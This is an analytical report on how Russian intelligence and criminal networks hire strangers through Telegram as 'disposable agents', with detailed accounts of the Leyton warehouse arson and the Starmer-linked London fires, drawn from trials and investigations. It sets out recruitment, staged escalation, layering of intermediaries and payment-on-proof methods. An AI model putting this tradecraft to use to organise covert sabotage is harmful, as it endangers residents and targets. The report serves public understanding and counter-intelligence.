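# How strangers are hired online as disposable agents for sabotage and crime

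## What a disposable agent is and how remote hiring works

A disposable agent is an untrained person who is hired for one or a few tasks, usually through a messaging app, and whose arrest does the hirer little harm. Since 2022 Russian intelligence services have used such people across Europe to set fires, deface monuments, photograph military sites and carry parcels. Iranian intelligence services and Swedish criminal gangs hire in much the same way. *Iran and Russia are stepping up hybrid campaigns in Britain* (Holden, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said Russia was stepping up its hybrid warfare (hostile acts short of open war) against Ukraine's allies.

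Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA (2025), and the country's three intelligence services warned the public about "Wegwerf-Agenten" (disposable agents), also known as low-level agents. They define these as people who commit crimes in Germany without any intelligence training, sometimes for small sums, and often without knowing who gave the order or what purpose the crime serves. The German government used the same wording in a reply to members of parliament, *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Federal prosecutors do not record whether a suspect was a disposable agent, so the government could not say how many investigations of such agents prosecutors had opened.

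Disposable agents differ from those whom an intelligence officer cultivates in person. The officer, often working from an embassy under diplomatic cover, meets a promising candidate, tries them out on small requests and over years trains them for harder ones. Riehle (2026), in *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works*, gives the Cold War example of Masaji Shii, a Japanese prisoner of war whom Soviet services recruited and sent home after ideological training. Shii reported at first by radio, later came under a KGB officer who handled agents in person, and became a damaging source inside US Army counterintelligence. Someone hired last week to burn a van can be replaced by placing another advert, but losing an agent like Shii means losing years of work.

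Riehle tells this story to argue against the word "disposable". Soviet services recruited many untrained people, hoped that some would develop, and handled them all with that in mind. Riehle thinks Russian services now do the same over Telegram. In Riehle's view, every arrest is a real loss because it alerts the other side to Russian methods, and calling recruits disposable encourages investigators to overlook those who are moving up. The more common account, reported by Euronews (2025), is that foreign operators discard these agents after a mission and rarely use them again.

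The data on reuse support Riehle. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, examined 145 low-level agents and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations. That share may be somewhat inflated, since people who take part in more operations give the police more chances to catch them. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the agents who worry Riehle most haven't been found and so are missing from any such dataset. But a reused agent can still be disposable. Disposability depends on how much the handler loses when the agent is caught, and a handler can use the same person four times and still abandon them with little loss when the police arrive.

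### Why Russia changed its method

Cultivating agents in person requires intelligence officers in the country, and European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officers after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* reports that by that November Europe had expelled more than 600 Russian officials, over 400 of whom MI5 judged to be spies. Two years later the number of expelled diplomats had passed 750, according to a later McCallum speech reported in Khaleej Times' *MI5 spy chief details security threats facing UK*. Governments also refused visas to suspected replacements, which kept Moscow from simply restaffing its embassies.

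Western officials link the hiring of strangers to the expulsions. The German government cites expulsions and stricter visa rules as part of the background to the central role of messaging apps in recruitment. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said in September 2024 that the Russians were using criminals because they could not use their own people. His remark appears in *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an investigation by OCCRP, a network of reporters who cover organised crime.

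The timing fits this explanation, but the governments that ordered the expulsions have some interest in presenting the new method as a symptom of weakness. A shortage of officers also explains only why nobody meets the recruit in person, not why Russia wants so many fires. The likelier reason for that is the war and the wish to wear down European support for Ukraine. Soviet services also handled agents remotely. Riehle points out that in hostile environments they told agents to buy a particular model of radio. But a handler with a phone can now reach thousands of strangers at almost no cost. The German government expects foreign services to keep using untrained people in the long run for this reason, so the practice would not necessarily end if the diplomats returned.

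Mass hiring needs skilled recruiters, and Russia already had some in the Wagner Group, a private military company whose founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led a failed mutiny in June 2023 and died in a plane crash that August. Wagner's recruiters had specialised in persuading young men from poor parts of Russia to fight in Ukraine. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing Western intelligence officials, that these recruiters now had the job of finding financially vulnerable Europeans for sabotage and violence. Kostina and Mazurenko (2026), in *FT: Wagner Group recruiters shift focus to organised sabotage in Europe*, and The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* both summarised the report.

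The officials described the Wagner network as an effective, if crude, tool for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Wagner already had popular Telegram channels, and its propagandists knew how to talk to the people they wanted to recruit. The FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, relies more on criminal networks and on diaspora communities in neighbouring countries, which according to Kostina and Mazurenko work less well for hiring in bulk. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the officials are anonymous. The officials said the drawback for Moscow is that amateurs hired through go-betweens, though cheap and plentiful, are less competent and worse at keeping secrets.

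### From advert to abandonment

Accounts from different countries describe roughly the same sequence, which begins with an advert in a Telegram channel or a direct approach. According to Euronews, recruiters watch who likes and comments on pro-Russian posts and conspiracy theories. Ukraine's military intelligence service, which is a party to the war, says they also use WhatsApp and Discord (UNN, *россия вербует агентов в ЕС через Telegram, WhatsApp и Discord*, 2026). Jan Paďourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, told Sahuquillo that recruiters offer well-paid jobs to people in personal or social difficulties and to known criminals (*Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*, 2026).

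Not every recruit is a stranger to the recruiter. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), produced with researchers at the think tank GLOBSEC, examines 172 perpetrators. Friends played a large part in recruiting the youngest of them, and handlers found others through prisons. Some Ukrainian refugees heard from an acquaintance who had stayed in occupied territory and now worked for the GRU.

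The vetting can be light. When a reporter in the OCCRP investigation wrote under an invented identity to an account called Privet Bot, the recruiter asked for personal details, proof of identity and military experience, and proposed crimes in the same short exchange. The process was slower in EBU's *Playing With Fire*, an investigation by European public broadcasters. A Belgian reporter spent several months in a pro-Russian hacking group on Telegram and went through several interviews about Russia, which were much like ordinary job interviews.

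The first task tends to be small. The Belgian reporter had to put up ten anti-NATO stickers in Brussels for the equivalent of 50 dollars in the group's own digital currency. Recruits who deliver are then offered more serious and better-paid work. ICCT researchers often found this staged escalation, which began with very simple tasks for very small amounts and in some cases led to major arson or explosives attacks. It works because a person who would refuse outright to burn down a warehouse may well agree to photograph one. The photograph may also be useful, since the German government notes that low-level agents scout targets for later sabotage and test how the security authorities react.

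After the task, the recruit sends proof of completion, normally a photo or video but sometimes a news report. The handler may or may not then pay. "You may well be 'ghosted' on payday," warned McCallum (2025) in *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, adding that a recruit who gets caught will not be included in any prisoner exchange. McCallum was trying to deter potential recruits, so the warning is not neutral evidence of how often handlers fail to pay. The claim that recruits are abandoned after capture is easier to believe, because a principal who helped them would be admitting to the crime.

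### What each layer knows

An official told the Financial Times that the GRU usually puts at least two layers of intermediaries between itself and the people it recruits.

| Layer | Role | What they typically know |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Wants the task done and gives the orders, directly or through others | The purpose; has no need to know who carries out the task |
| Handler | The person or account that instructs recruits and reports to the principal | The task and the next link up |
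| Intermediary | Passes on tasks or money; often a recruit who hires others | The handler's account name, and the people below |
| Recruit | Carries out the task | The target, the promised pay and one contact |

Schuurman found strongly hierarchical networks divided into separate cells, but also Russian officers careless enough to expose direct links to the people doing the work. According to the abstract of the full study, *Russia's low-level agents*, this carelessness limits Moscow's ability to claim ignorance.

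Low-level recruits vary widely in how much they know about whom they work for. A German security source told OCCRP that recruits often do not know whether they are working for organised crime or for a secret service. Hans-Jakob Schindler writes in the Counter Extremism Project's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025) that someone hired for a single purpose learns little about Russian intelligence structures, and so has little to tell the police. But the ICCT researchers identified 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views, and all but one of them knew whom they were serving.

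Some handlers lie about the purpose as well as the client. In one case in the ICCT data, after a first arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. Anyone who accepted would have known that the job was arson, but been wrong about who wanted it and why. An unwitting recruit, meaning one who does not know the real purpose or client, may therefore still know that the job is a crime.

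### Denial and standards of proof

Russia denies involvement, so attribution rests on courts, prosecutors and intelligence services, which apply different standards of evidence when they blame Russia. A criminal court requires a very high degree of certainty and lets the defence challenge the evidence. A prosecutor needs only enough evidence to bring a charge. An intelligence service judges what is probable, often from material it will not publish. Even a court that convicts someone of setting a fire may have little evidence about who was messaging the arsonist.

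Reporters for EBU reviewed nearly 80 incidents since the start of 2024 that authorities or news reports had tied to Russian-affiliated actors. They counted ten as proven and found that 16 had another cause or no Russian link. The rest were still at the stage of charges or open investigations. The reporters also accepted claims of responsibility by Russian-linked groups as proof, which is a loose standard because such groups have every reason to boast.

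Undercounting is likely too. RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia's 'Disposable Agents'*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says a single campaign can stay hidden when one police force investigates a warehouse fire as arson and another treats the surveillance of a barracks as espionage. Many cases also become public only when an investigation ends, and the ICCT researchers had to add 29 older incidents to their list for this reason. The law can lag as well, since many national security doctrines take too little account of criminals and other non-state helpers. In the first ICCT and GLOBSEC study, which DW covered, the researchers argued that such gaps make it easier for Russia to deny involvement.

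### Three problems of hiring at a distance

Economists have a standard framework for cases where one party, the principal, hires another and cannot watch them work. Three of the problems they describe apply to remote hiring, whether the principal is an officer in Moscow, a gang leader abroad or an AI system.

Adverse selection is the problem of attracting the wrong workers. A homeowner who picks the cheapest roofer from an online advert cannot tell a good one from a bad one, and the low price attracts roofers whom nobody else will hire. An offer of quick money for arson is an extreme case, because careful people with other options turn it down. OCCRP quotes Moore's complaint about criminals: "They are not reliable, they are not particularly professional". Some applicants have no intention of doing the job. Both undercover reporters got past the vetting with made-up stories, and a police officer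 could presumably do the same. Stricter vetting would catch more impostors, but it would slow down a method that is meant to save time.

Once someone has the job, the principal faces moral hazard, because the worker can shirk or cheat unseen. A dog walker paid for an hour can come back after twenty minutes, and the owner, who is at work, never finds out. A recruit can likewise do half the job, or claim a fire that somebody else started. The usual remedy is to demand proof of completion, but a video of flames does not show who lit them. Recruiters have good reason to know this, since the adverts that OCCRP examined passed off footage of old accidents as sabotage. Demanding a video also creates evidence that the police may later find on the recruit's phone. Each extra layer in the chain adds the same problem, because a handler who relies on an intermediary has to wonder whether the intermediary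 is cheating too.

The last problem is that either side can break its promise, which economists call a commitment problem. When two strangers in different cities agree on the sale of a used bicycle, whoever pays or ships first can be cheated. Ordinary trade reduces this risk with contracts, courts and customer reviews, but these don't help a recruit whose handler withholds the fee for an arson, or a handler whose recruit vanishes with an advance. Paying only after the job, as OCCRP's recruiter insisted on doing, protects the handler and leaves the recruit with all of the risk of being cheated.

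Starting with small jobs and moving to more serious ones eases the problem a little, because each job completed and paid for gives both sides some reason to trust each other on the next. A handler who wants a recruit to set a second fire also has a reason to pay for the first. The recruit most likely to go unpaid is therefore the one the handler doesn't plan to use again, and a recruit who realizes this has good reason to cheat first.

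## The warehouse fire in Leyton, London, March 2024

Shortly before midnight on 20 March 2024, two young men climbed into an industrial estate in Leyton, east London, and set fire to two warehouses while a third waited in a car with the driver. The companies inside sent parcels to Ukraine, including Starlink satellite terminals. In October 2025, Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb jailed six men at the Central Criminal Court over the fire and a later plot. Her *Sentencing Remarks* trace the order from a Telegram account through four layers of recruits to the man who lit the petrol.

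She found that the Wagner Group had commissioned the attack. Britain had banned Wagner as a terrorist organisation in September 2023, and by then the Russian leadership had taken direct control of it. The scholar Kevin Riehle testified at the trial that the GRU was probably behind the plot, acting through Wagner, according to the Associated Press (2025). The Kremlin says that nobody has ever shown it proof of a sabotage campaign. The defendants had little reason to dispute the link to Wagner, since the organiser had pleaded guilty and the men at the scene were arguing that they knew nothing about it. But the police also had the organiser's messages, so the finding rests on more than the pleas.

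### How Earl came to work for Wagner

The organiser, Dylan Earl, was 20 at the time of the fire. He lived with his parents in Leicestershire, worked for his father and ran a profitable cocaine business. On 23 June 2023 he joined a Telegram channel called AP Wagner Chat, which had 47 other members and carried pro-Russian propaganda in Russian. He soon made contact with two accounts, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. The police treated these as two usernames for one account, according to the Waltham Forest Echo's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at Leyton warehouse jailed*, so Earl may have had only one handler. The two sides wrote mostly in Russian, with Earl using Google Translate.

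The handler wanted Earl to do more than set a fire. Reuters reporters Tobin and Holden describe hundreds of messages in which the handler encouraged Earl to find contacts among football hooligans, Irish republican militants and major crime groups. On 16 March, four days before the fire, Privet Bot asked whether Earl could get into bank accounts holding money meant for Ukraine. Earl also told people online that he worked for a private military company and would pay well for intelligence. One person replied that he was serving in the British armed forces and could get whatever Earl's superiors wanted, within reason.

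The Leyton fire was the first mission Earl completed. *Drug dealer who organized Russia-linked arson attack in UK jailed* (Edwards, 2025) reports that he had his target within days of contacting Privet Bot. Handlers elsewhere have often started recruits on small jobs, such as putting up stickers or taking photographs, but the judge described nothing like that here. Skipping the small jobs saved time, but the handler learned how well Earl followed instructions only after the warehouse fire.

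### The chain on 20 March

Earl offered the "mission" to Jake Reeves, a contact in south London who worked at Gatwick airport. Reeves recruited Nii Mensah, a friend he knew from college, and Mensah was soon dealing with Earl directly. Earl sent him pictures of the site. Mensah then brought in Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius Asmena, who found a driver through his own mother. The chain ran like this:

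Wagner Group → Privet Bot and Lucky Strike → Earl → Reeves → Mensah → Rose and Asmena → driver

| Person and age at the time | Part in the fire | What he knew that night | Total sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl, 20 | Took the job from the handler and passed it on | That it served Russia and harmed Ukraine | 17 years in custody, 6 on licence |
| Jake Reeves, 22 | Recruited Mensah | That the job was arson, but not why or for whom | 12 years in custody, 1 on licence |
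| Nii Mensah, 21 | Recruited Rose and Asmena, filmed the fire | The same as Reeves | 9 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Jakeem Rose, 21 | Lit the fire | The same as Reeves | 8 years 10 months in custody, 1 year on licence |
| Ugnius Asmena, 19 | Found the driver, waited in the car | The same as Reeves, on the jury's verdict | 7 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| The driver | Drove the others there and back | Denied any part in the plan | None: the jury acquitted him |

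Time on licence is time under supervision after release. The totals for Earl, Reeves and Rose include other offences, such as Earl's drug dealing and Rose's carrying a knife to the fire.

Prosecutors accepted that Reeves and the three younger men learned the purpose of the fire only afterwards. Reeves told a probation officer that someone online had described the target as a "bad person". According to The Independent, Asmena told the jury he had thought the others were planning to steal a car. But the jury convicted him of arson that was reckless as to whether it endangered life. Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena had all agreed to commit a serious crime for money without knowing who wanted it.

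Earl never met the men who went to the warehouse, but below Reeves, recruitment passed between people who knew each other offline. This partly explains how a handler who couldn't vet anyone in London could assemble a team in a day. Mensah could ask around among people he already trusted instead of advertising for an arsonist, and the handler benefited from that trust without having to build it.

### Checking the work and withholding the fee

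Mensah filmed Rose lighting the fire and streamed it live to Earl. The judge said he used Telegram, while the police said he used FaceTime and that Reeves was watching too. Twenty minutes later Mensah sent a message that both units were alight. He then watched the story break on news sites and began asking for his money. The news coverage was a useful second check that the fire had happened, since a recruit can't easily fake it. About half an hour after the fire started, the handler sent Earl a one-word message in Russian, "Excellent".

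By then families were leaving the flats next door, the nearest of which were above offices five metres from the warehouse wall. Yevhen Harasym, a lorry driver who had been resting in his cab, tried to put the fire out himself. Sixty firefighters with eight fire engines tackled it. Nobody was hurt. The businesses lost nearly £200,000, and repairs and insurance costs brought the total to about £1.3 million. The judge called the crime unsophisticated. Cameras recorded Mensah and Rose at the scene, and Rose dropped a knife, which the Crown Prosecution Service said carried his DNA.

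The handler then refused to pay the full fee. The judge said this was because the men had carried out the arson clumsily. In messages shown at trial, the handler gave another reason, complaining that Earl had "rushed into burning these warehouses without my approval". BBC News' *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London* also reports that Earl was due £9,000 and got less because he acted early. The handler's first reaction was praise, so either complaint may have been an excuse.

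Earl told a psychiatrist that he received 5,000 euros in cryptocurrency, a little under half of what he was due. There is no evidence that Mensah was paid. This roughly fits the idea that handlers pay the people they want to use again, since Privet Bot had further plans for Earl and no dealings with Mensah. Reeves said he was to get £8,000, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, more than twice Earl's fee. If these figures are right, an intermediary was promising money he had no prospect of receiving, but they may be unreliable because both men gave them to probation officers before sentencing.

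Privet Bot, the handler, responded to the early start by telling Earl that he must get proper approval for the next fire and give the place and time in advance. Working from a distance, the handler had little means of enforcing this rule except the fee. Lotta Hakala, an analyst at Finland's security service, told the Associated Press that Russian services try to keep strict control of targets and methods but sometimes fail.

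### The Mayfair plot

The next targets were Hedonism, a wine shop in Mayfair, and Hide, a nearby restaurant. Both belonged to Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian businessman in exile who had criticised President Putin and the war. Earl commissioned someone to film the premises, and he and Reeves discussed kidnapping Chichvarkin and sending him to Russia to face prison. Reeves now knew who the client was and boasted about it to a friend. He also went back to Mensah to ask if he knew anyone who would cause an explosion in Mayfair for £20,000 to £30,000.

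Earl also approached Ashton Evans, a 19-year-old in South Wales who bought cocaine from him. Evans agreed a price of £25,000. There were 34 flats above the two businesses. Earl warned Evans that there were homes there, and both said they would rather nobody got hurt, but neither dropped the idea. Earl also said that he would get no more than a quarter of the money unless the building burned down completely. Such a condition encourages the people carrying out an attack to cause more destruction, even if they say they want to avoid casualties.

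It is hard to know how many of these men meant to go through with it. Reeves said he was stringing Earl along to get the money he was owed for Leyton, and the judge accepted that this may have been part of his motive. Evans said he was doing the same to get a refund on some bad cocaine. The jury nevertheless convicted Evans of failing to disclose information about terrorist acts, and he received nine years in custody, three of them for drug dealing. Earl couldn't tell willing accomplices from people who were stalling, and his handler had the same trouble with him. The judge still thought the attack would very likely have gone ahead if the police had not intervened.

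Local officers treated the Leyton fire as ordinary arson until they learned that someone had also set fire to a Madrid warehouse belonging to the same Ukrainian company. Counter-terrorism detectives then took over and arrested Earl on 10 April 2024, three weeks after the Leyton fire. His phone held videos of the fire and more than 5,000 instant messages. Police arrested Reeves and Mensah the following week, Evans in May, and Rose and Asmena in August. Nobody above Earl in the chain has been tried.

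### An undercover applicant

Privet Bot kept recruiting after Earl's arrest. On 10 July 2024 the undercover reporter in the OCCRP investigation wrote to the account, posing as Valeri Ivanov, an Estonian land surveyor who wanted extra money. The account had advertised at least eight times in a year on Grey Zone, a Wagner-linked Telegram channel with about 550,000 subscribers. Copies of the adverts also appeared on Facebook, the Russian network VKontakte and the gaming platform Steam.

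Ivanov first got automated menus for choosing his language and country, and then a person seems to have taken over. The recruiter offered $10,000 or more for burning military equipment and the same for a murder. He considered a civilian car too minor a target to count as a mission. He was disappointed that Ivanov worked alone, because a group could do more.

The recruiter vetted Ivanov's identity and military experience, and asked whether he had ever killed anyone or committed a crime. He accepted a scan of a fake identity document and didn't test Ivanov's politics. He then told Ivanov to practise for an arson attack and send a video, which would have been an easy way to test whether he was serious and would also have given the handler incriminating footage to keep.

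Ivanov asked for a specific target, and the recruiter told him to suggest one. This is compatible with the complaint that Earl had acted without approval, because a handler abroad benefits when local people find targets, as long as he keeps the final decision. The risk is that people rewarded for ideas and initiative will sometimes act without approval.

When OCCRP published its investigation in September 2024, it could not connect Privet Bot to any particular attack, but the Leyton trial later did. After the reporters sent questions to Telegram, the company blocked Grey Zone for app users with EU phone numbers, though people could still open it in a browser. Edwards describes the Privet Bot account as defunct. Indrek Kannik, who runs an Estonian security think tank, called this kind of recruitment "trash fishing" because few approaches succeed but each costs almost nothing.

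### Sentencing people who did not know the purpose

The main legal dispute at sentencing was over Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena, who did not know on the night of the fire that it was for Wagner. Two provisions of the Sentencing Act 2020 can increase the sentence here, and they treat a defendant's ignorance differently.

Section 69A covers offences that meet the "foreign power condition". The offender must have acted for or on behalf of a foreign power, and must have known this or ought reasonably to have known it. Earl met the condition, but prosecutors did not argue that the other four did.

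Under section 69, an offence has a "terrorist connection" if it is an act of terrorism, takes place in the course of one, or serves the purposes of terrorism. In a case like Leyton, terrorism means serious damage to property, done to advance a political or ideological cause and designed to influence a government or intimidate a section of the public. Section 69 does not specify what the offender must know.

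Prosecutors said that the people who ordered the fire had supplied the design and the purpose, so the terrorist connection applied to everyone who took part. Reeves's barrister replied that there is no terrorism without a terrorist purpose, and that it would be unfair for Earl's knowledge to make his co-defendants more culpable. The judge agreed with the prosecution because Parliament had written a knowledge requirement into the foreign power condition but not into section 69, and she took the difference to be deliberate.

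She also gave the example of a burglar paid to steal a locked case. If the case turns out to hold medicine for a gravely ill person, the theft is more serious than if it held somebody's lunch, even though the burglar didn't know what was inside, because he agreed to take the case as he found it. On this view, the terrorist connection bears mainly on harm, and an offender's ignorance reduces how much it adds to his sentence. For Mensah, Rose and Asmena, she called the effect "moderate". They must still serve their full custodial terms for the arson and comply with notification requirements for 15 years.

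The example is convincing about harm, because supporters of Ukraine in Britain had reason to be frightened by the fire whether or not Rose knew why he was lighting it. It is less convincing about "purpose". A purpose has to be somebody's, and under the judge's reading, the client's purpose can count against a man who never heard of the client.

Another judge has since approached section 69 differently. Johnson (2026), in *R v Head and others*, sentenced four activists who had smashed up an arms factory. He held that the court must apply the test to each defendant separately, so one might meet it and another might not, and he looked at what each had been trying to achieve. If the client's purpose is enough, it is hard to see how the test could ever give different results for two people who burn down the same building. But Johnson's defendants all knew what cause they were serving, so he did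 not have to decide how the test applies to someone who doesn't. His ruling and the earlier one were both made at first instance, so neither binds other judges. In the same month, the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026) dealt with a London arsonist who did not know his client's cause, and they contain no finding of a terrorist connection.

Reeves pleaded guilty under the National Security Act 2023 to agreeing to accept money from a foreign intelligence service. The offence requires that the person knew, or ought to have known, where the money came from. He and Earl were the first people convicted under the Act. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Sentencing Bill note on State Threat Offenders* (2025) points out that the Act applies to criminal proxies as much as to undeclared intelligence officers, and that offenders need no ideological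 commitment. A bill described in the Independent Reviewer of State Threat Legislation's *Note on Receipt of Information* (2026) would add an offence of receiving a benefit from a designated body, so that police could intervene before a proxy does something more serious.

### Belief or greed

ICCT researchers class Earl's group among the 26 pro-Kremlin recruits they call "believers", who acted out of conviction, though most also took money. The label seems to fit Earl, who sought out Wagner himself and said he wanted to fight for it. Police also found a Russian flag at his home. But the label can't be right for the whole group, since Mensah, Rose and Asmena did not know that Russia was involved.

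The judge concluded that Earl's main motive was "simple and ugly greed". She discounted his expressions of support for Russia because she thought they might have been role play, but she did not find that he had no such beliefs. A sentencing judge has to be sure of a fact before holding it against a defendant, while researchers sorting 172 people into types can go with what looks likely.

Money alone doesn't explain why Earl took the job. His phone showed a cryptocurrency balance of more than £58,000 and pictures of bundled cash worth about £175,000. For someone with that kind of income, £9,000 is not much for a crime that carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. He may have expected better-paid work to follow. He also seems to have enjoyed feeling important. He promised to be "the best spy you have ever seen", and the handler called him "our dagger in Europe", recommended a television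 drama about Soviet spies as a manual and said that he would be sharpened for more serious battles. The last remark gives some support to Riehle's view that Russian services hope to develop the amateurs they hire, though the handler may also have used flattery to avoid paying the full fee.

Earl's lawyers offered a third explanation, that a chatbot operated by Wagner had groomed him (Gardham, 2025, *Ringleader behind arson attack and kidnap plot was 'groomed' by Russian chatbot*). The word "chatbot" is misleading, because OCCRP found that a person was answering the messages. The judge accepted that bullying and isolation might explain why the approach appealed to Earl, but she rejected the claim of grooming. He was already running a drug business and had recruited other people himself, and psychiatric assessments found that his intellectual functioning was average.

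A mixed motive for Earl fits the evidence best. He probably went to the Wagner channel out of sympathy for Russia and stayed for money and self-importance. The men he sent to Leyton did it only for the money, so anyone watching pro-Russian channels for likely saboteurs might have noticed Earl but would have missed all of them.

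## The London fires at addresses linked to Keir Starmer, May 2025

In the early hours of 8 May 2025, Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian living in south London, set fire to a parked Toyota in Kentish Town, north London. Three nights later he set fire to the front door of a house nearby, and the next night he did the same at another house. Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister at the time, had once owned the car. He had also been a director of the company that managed the first house, and he still owned the second, where his sister-in-law's family was living. Lavrynovych did not know or care about Starmer's connections to them. He had taken the jobs from a Telegram contact saved in his phone as "EL Money", whom he had never met.

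At the Central Criminal Court in June 2026, Mr Justice Garnham sentenced Lavrynovych to seven years in prison and Stanislav Carpiuc, who had helped him, to two. In his sentencing remarks, the judge called Lavrynovych a pawn in "some unknown cause". In the Leyton case, the court could trace the order from the man who lit the fire up to the Wagner Group. Here it could trace the order only as far as EL, and it never learned whether EL wanted the fires himself or was a handler passing on someone else's orders.

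### Seven months of small jobs

Lavrynovych looked for work on Telegram and had posted that he would take any job. EL was advertising in the same chats and hired him in September 2024 to put up posters, according to *The Starmer arson plot* (Davis, 2026). Davis writes for HOPE not hate, a campaign group against the far right that investigated EL with the BBC. EL's advert offered £500 for printing and putting up 40 leaflets, or £12.50 each. At the trial, a detective described a fee of £2 a flyer, according to *Starmer Arson Plot Trial*, the court diary of VP News, a small news outlet.

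Some of the posters advertised Direct Action, a network that posed as a British far-right group. EL wanted another, an anti-Muslim poster made to look like the work of Hindus, put up in Southall, a part of London with large Hindu, Sikh and Muslim communities. Davis found that EL then used a false name to share pictures of it in Muslim Facebook groups. The Insider's *“Young Russian diplomat” behind the 2025 arson attacks* (2026) reports that Lavrynovych also admitted in court to taking part in two anti-Islamic graffiti attacks. These jobs fit the pattern of staged escalation. Besides testing a new recruit, they gave EL propaganda that would have been usable even if Lavrynovych had gone no further.

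By the spring there was a price list, with £500 for blacking out a car windscreen and £2,000 for setting a car on fire. According to an analysis in The Moscow Times of messages from the trial, an online acquaintance warned Lavrynovych that there must be a catch, and he replied that nobody in England cared. He also looked for helpers on Instagram, where one person answered that arson was a crime but showed interest in blacking out a windscreen.

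Davis reports that EL's network also approached professional graffiti artists, one of whom was supposed to spray a verse of the Quran on what turned out to be the wall of a Conservative Party club. All of them pulled out when they saw how odd the project was. Lavrynovych had more reason to stay. The judge found that he could not always afford to eat, wanted to send his father in Ukraine money for medical treatment, and had a low level of intellectual functioning. He had no criminal record.

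He had no sympathy for Russia either, unlike Dylan Earl in the Leyton case. He told detectives that Russia was in the wrong in Ukraine and that Vladimir Putin was a terrorist. He said he had never heard of Starmer, though he knew of Boris Johnson. These statements are weak evidence on their own, because he lied in the same interviews about where he had been on the nights of the fires. But the judge also concluded that he had acted for cash and had not asked whose car it was.

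### A burnt car and two seconds of film

To get paid for burning the car, Lavrynovych had to send EL a video of the fire. He lit it and handed his phone to Petro Pochynok, who had come to help him. Pochynok filmed for two seconds, put the phone down and ran. According to Sky News' *Sir Keir Starmer arson trial hears Ukrainian 'did a bad job'*, Lavrynovych testified that EL complained that the video showed no burning car and might not be genuine. EL sent him back the next day to film more, but the car was gone by then, and EL paid him nothing.

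In fact the fire had destroyed the car, which was worth about £17,500. News reports might have confirmed this, as they did at Leyton, but investigators did not at first think the fire was suspicious, and it attracted little attention. So Lavrynovych had done the job but couldn't prove it, and he bore the whole loss. EL may also have believed him and used the bad film as an excuse.

EL then offered him money to set fire to houses in the same area, and he "readily agreed". The judge did not say how much EL offered. The fee for the car is also uncertain, since it was £2,000 on the price list but Lavrynovych told the jury it was £3,000. EL had just refused to pay him but had paid him for earlier work, and a recruit who is owed money may think his best chance of getting it is to please the person who owes it.

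Lavrynovych, however, said he had refused the car job until EL threatened him, saying he knew where Lavrynovych lived. Prosecutors responded that more than 300 messages over seven months showed a "good working relationship", according to the Irish Examiner's *Arson attacks on Starmer property allegedly plotted by Russian-speaking 'El Money'*. The judge did not list threats as a mitigating factor. *Amateur saboteurs*, by Holden and Tobin, reports that shortly after midnight on 13 May, about an hour before police raided his home, Lavrynovych told EL he hoped to shake his hand soon. The message fits the prosecution's account better, though a frightened man might also flatter the person threatening him.

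A resident of the first house had to escape onto the roof, and smoke woke a nine-year-old girl in the second. Nobody was injured. The judge rejected Lavrynovych's claim that EL had told him the buildings were empty, because the only evidence for it was his word and anyone looking at the street could see that people lived there. The jury acquitted him of intending to endanger life, as his barrister's chambers, Garden Court, note in *James Scobie KC* (2026), but convicted him of being reckless about whether he endangered life.

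EL's messages suggest that payment for the later fires depended on publicity. After one of them, he complained that it was "all dead quiet so far". When coverage appeared, he wrote, "there is news, you will receive crypto". Under such an arrangement, a recruit could light a fire and still go unpaid if no newspaper reported it. Paying by coverage also favours more newsworthy attacks, such as a fire at a family's front door rather than a burnt car.

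EL told Lavrynovych only after the last fire that he had attacked the home of a very high-ranking person. EL told him to leave London and get back in touch a week later, and promised him money, as well as a lawyer if the police detained him. The Moscow Times analysis takes this as a sign that EL did not want to lose a compliant recruit. Lavrynovych never got the money, according to the Associated Press (2026), but police arrested him about a day after the third fire, so EL had little time to pay. The missing payment is therefore weak evidence against the idea that handlers pay the people they hope to use again.

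### The friend and the man who ran

Carpiuc was a Romanian citizen born in Ukraine who worked in a hotel. He knew exactly what Lavrynovych was planning for the car. He declined to take part but put him in touch with Pochynok and encouraged him with calls and messages before and after the fire. The judge considered Carpiuc's most significant role to be trying to collect the money for the crimes.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Two men convicted of arson attacks on north London properties* (2026) describes Carpiuc as a coordinator who helped with planning and arranged payment. The judge called his role a supporting one. Carpiuc had not asked for a reward and was never promised more than £100. He acted partly to help Lavrynovych pay for his father's treatment. The intermediaries at Leyton expected thousands of pounds, whereas Carpiuc cost EL almost nothing.

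The judge also counted Carpiuc's age in his favour, giving it as 22. Carpiuc was 26 at the time of the fires and 27 at sentencing, according to the date of birth published by police and prosecutors. Lavrynovych was 22 at sentencing, so the judge may have confused the two men.

The jury acquitted Pochynok, who was also on trial for conspiracy. The Metropolitan Police's *Two men convicted of conspiracy to commit arson* (2026) and the prosecutors both confirm the verdict. The judge found that Pochynok had agreed to help without knowing what the job was, and that he wanted no part in it once he realised. When police stopped Carpiuc at Luton airport, where he was about to fly to Romania, he had given them a largely true account of Pochynok's involvement.

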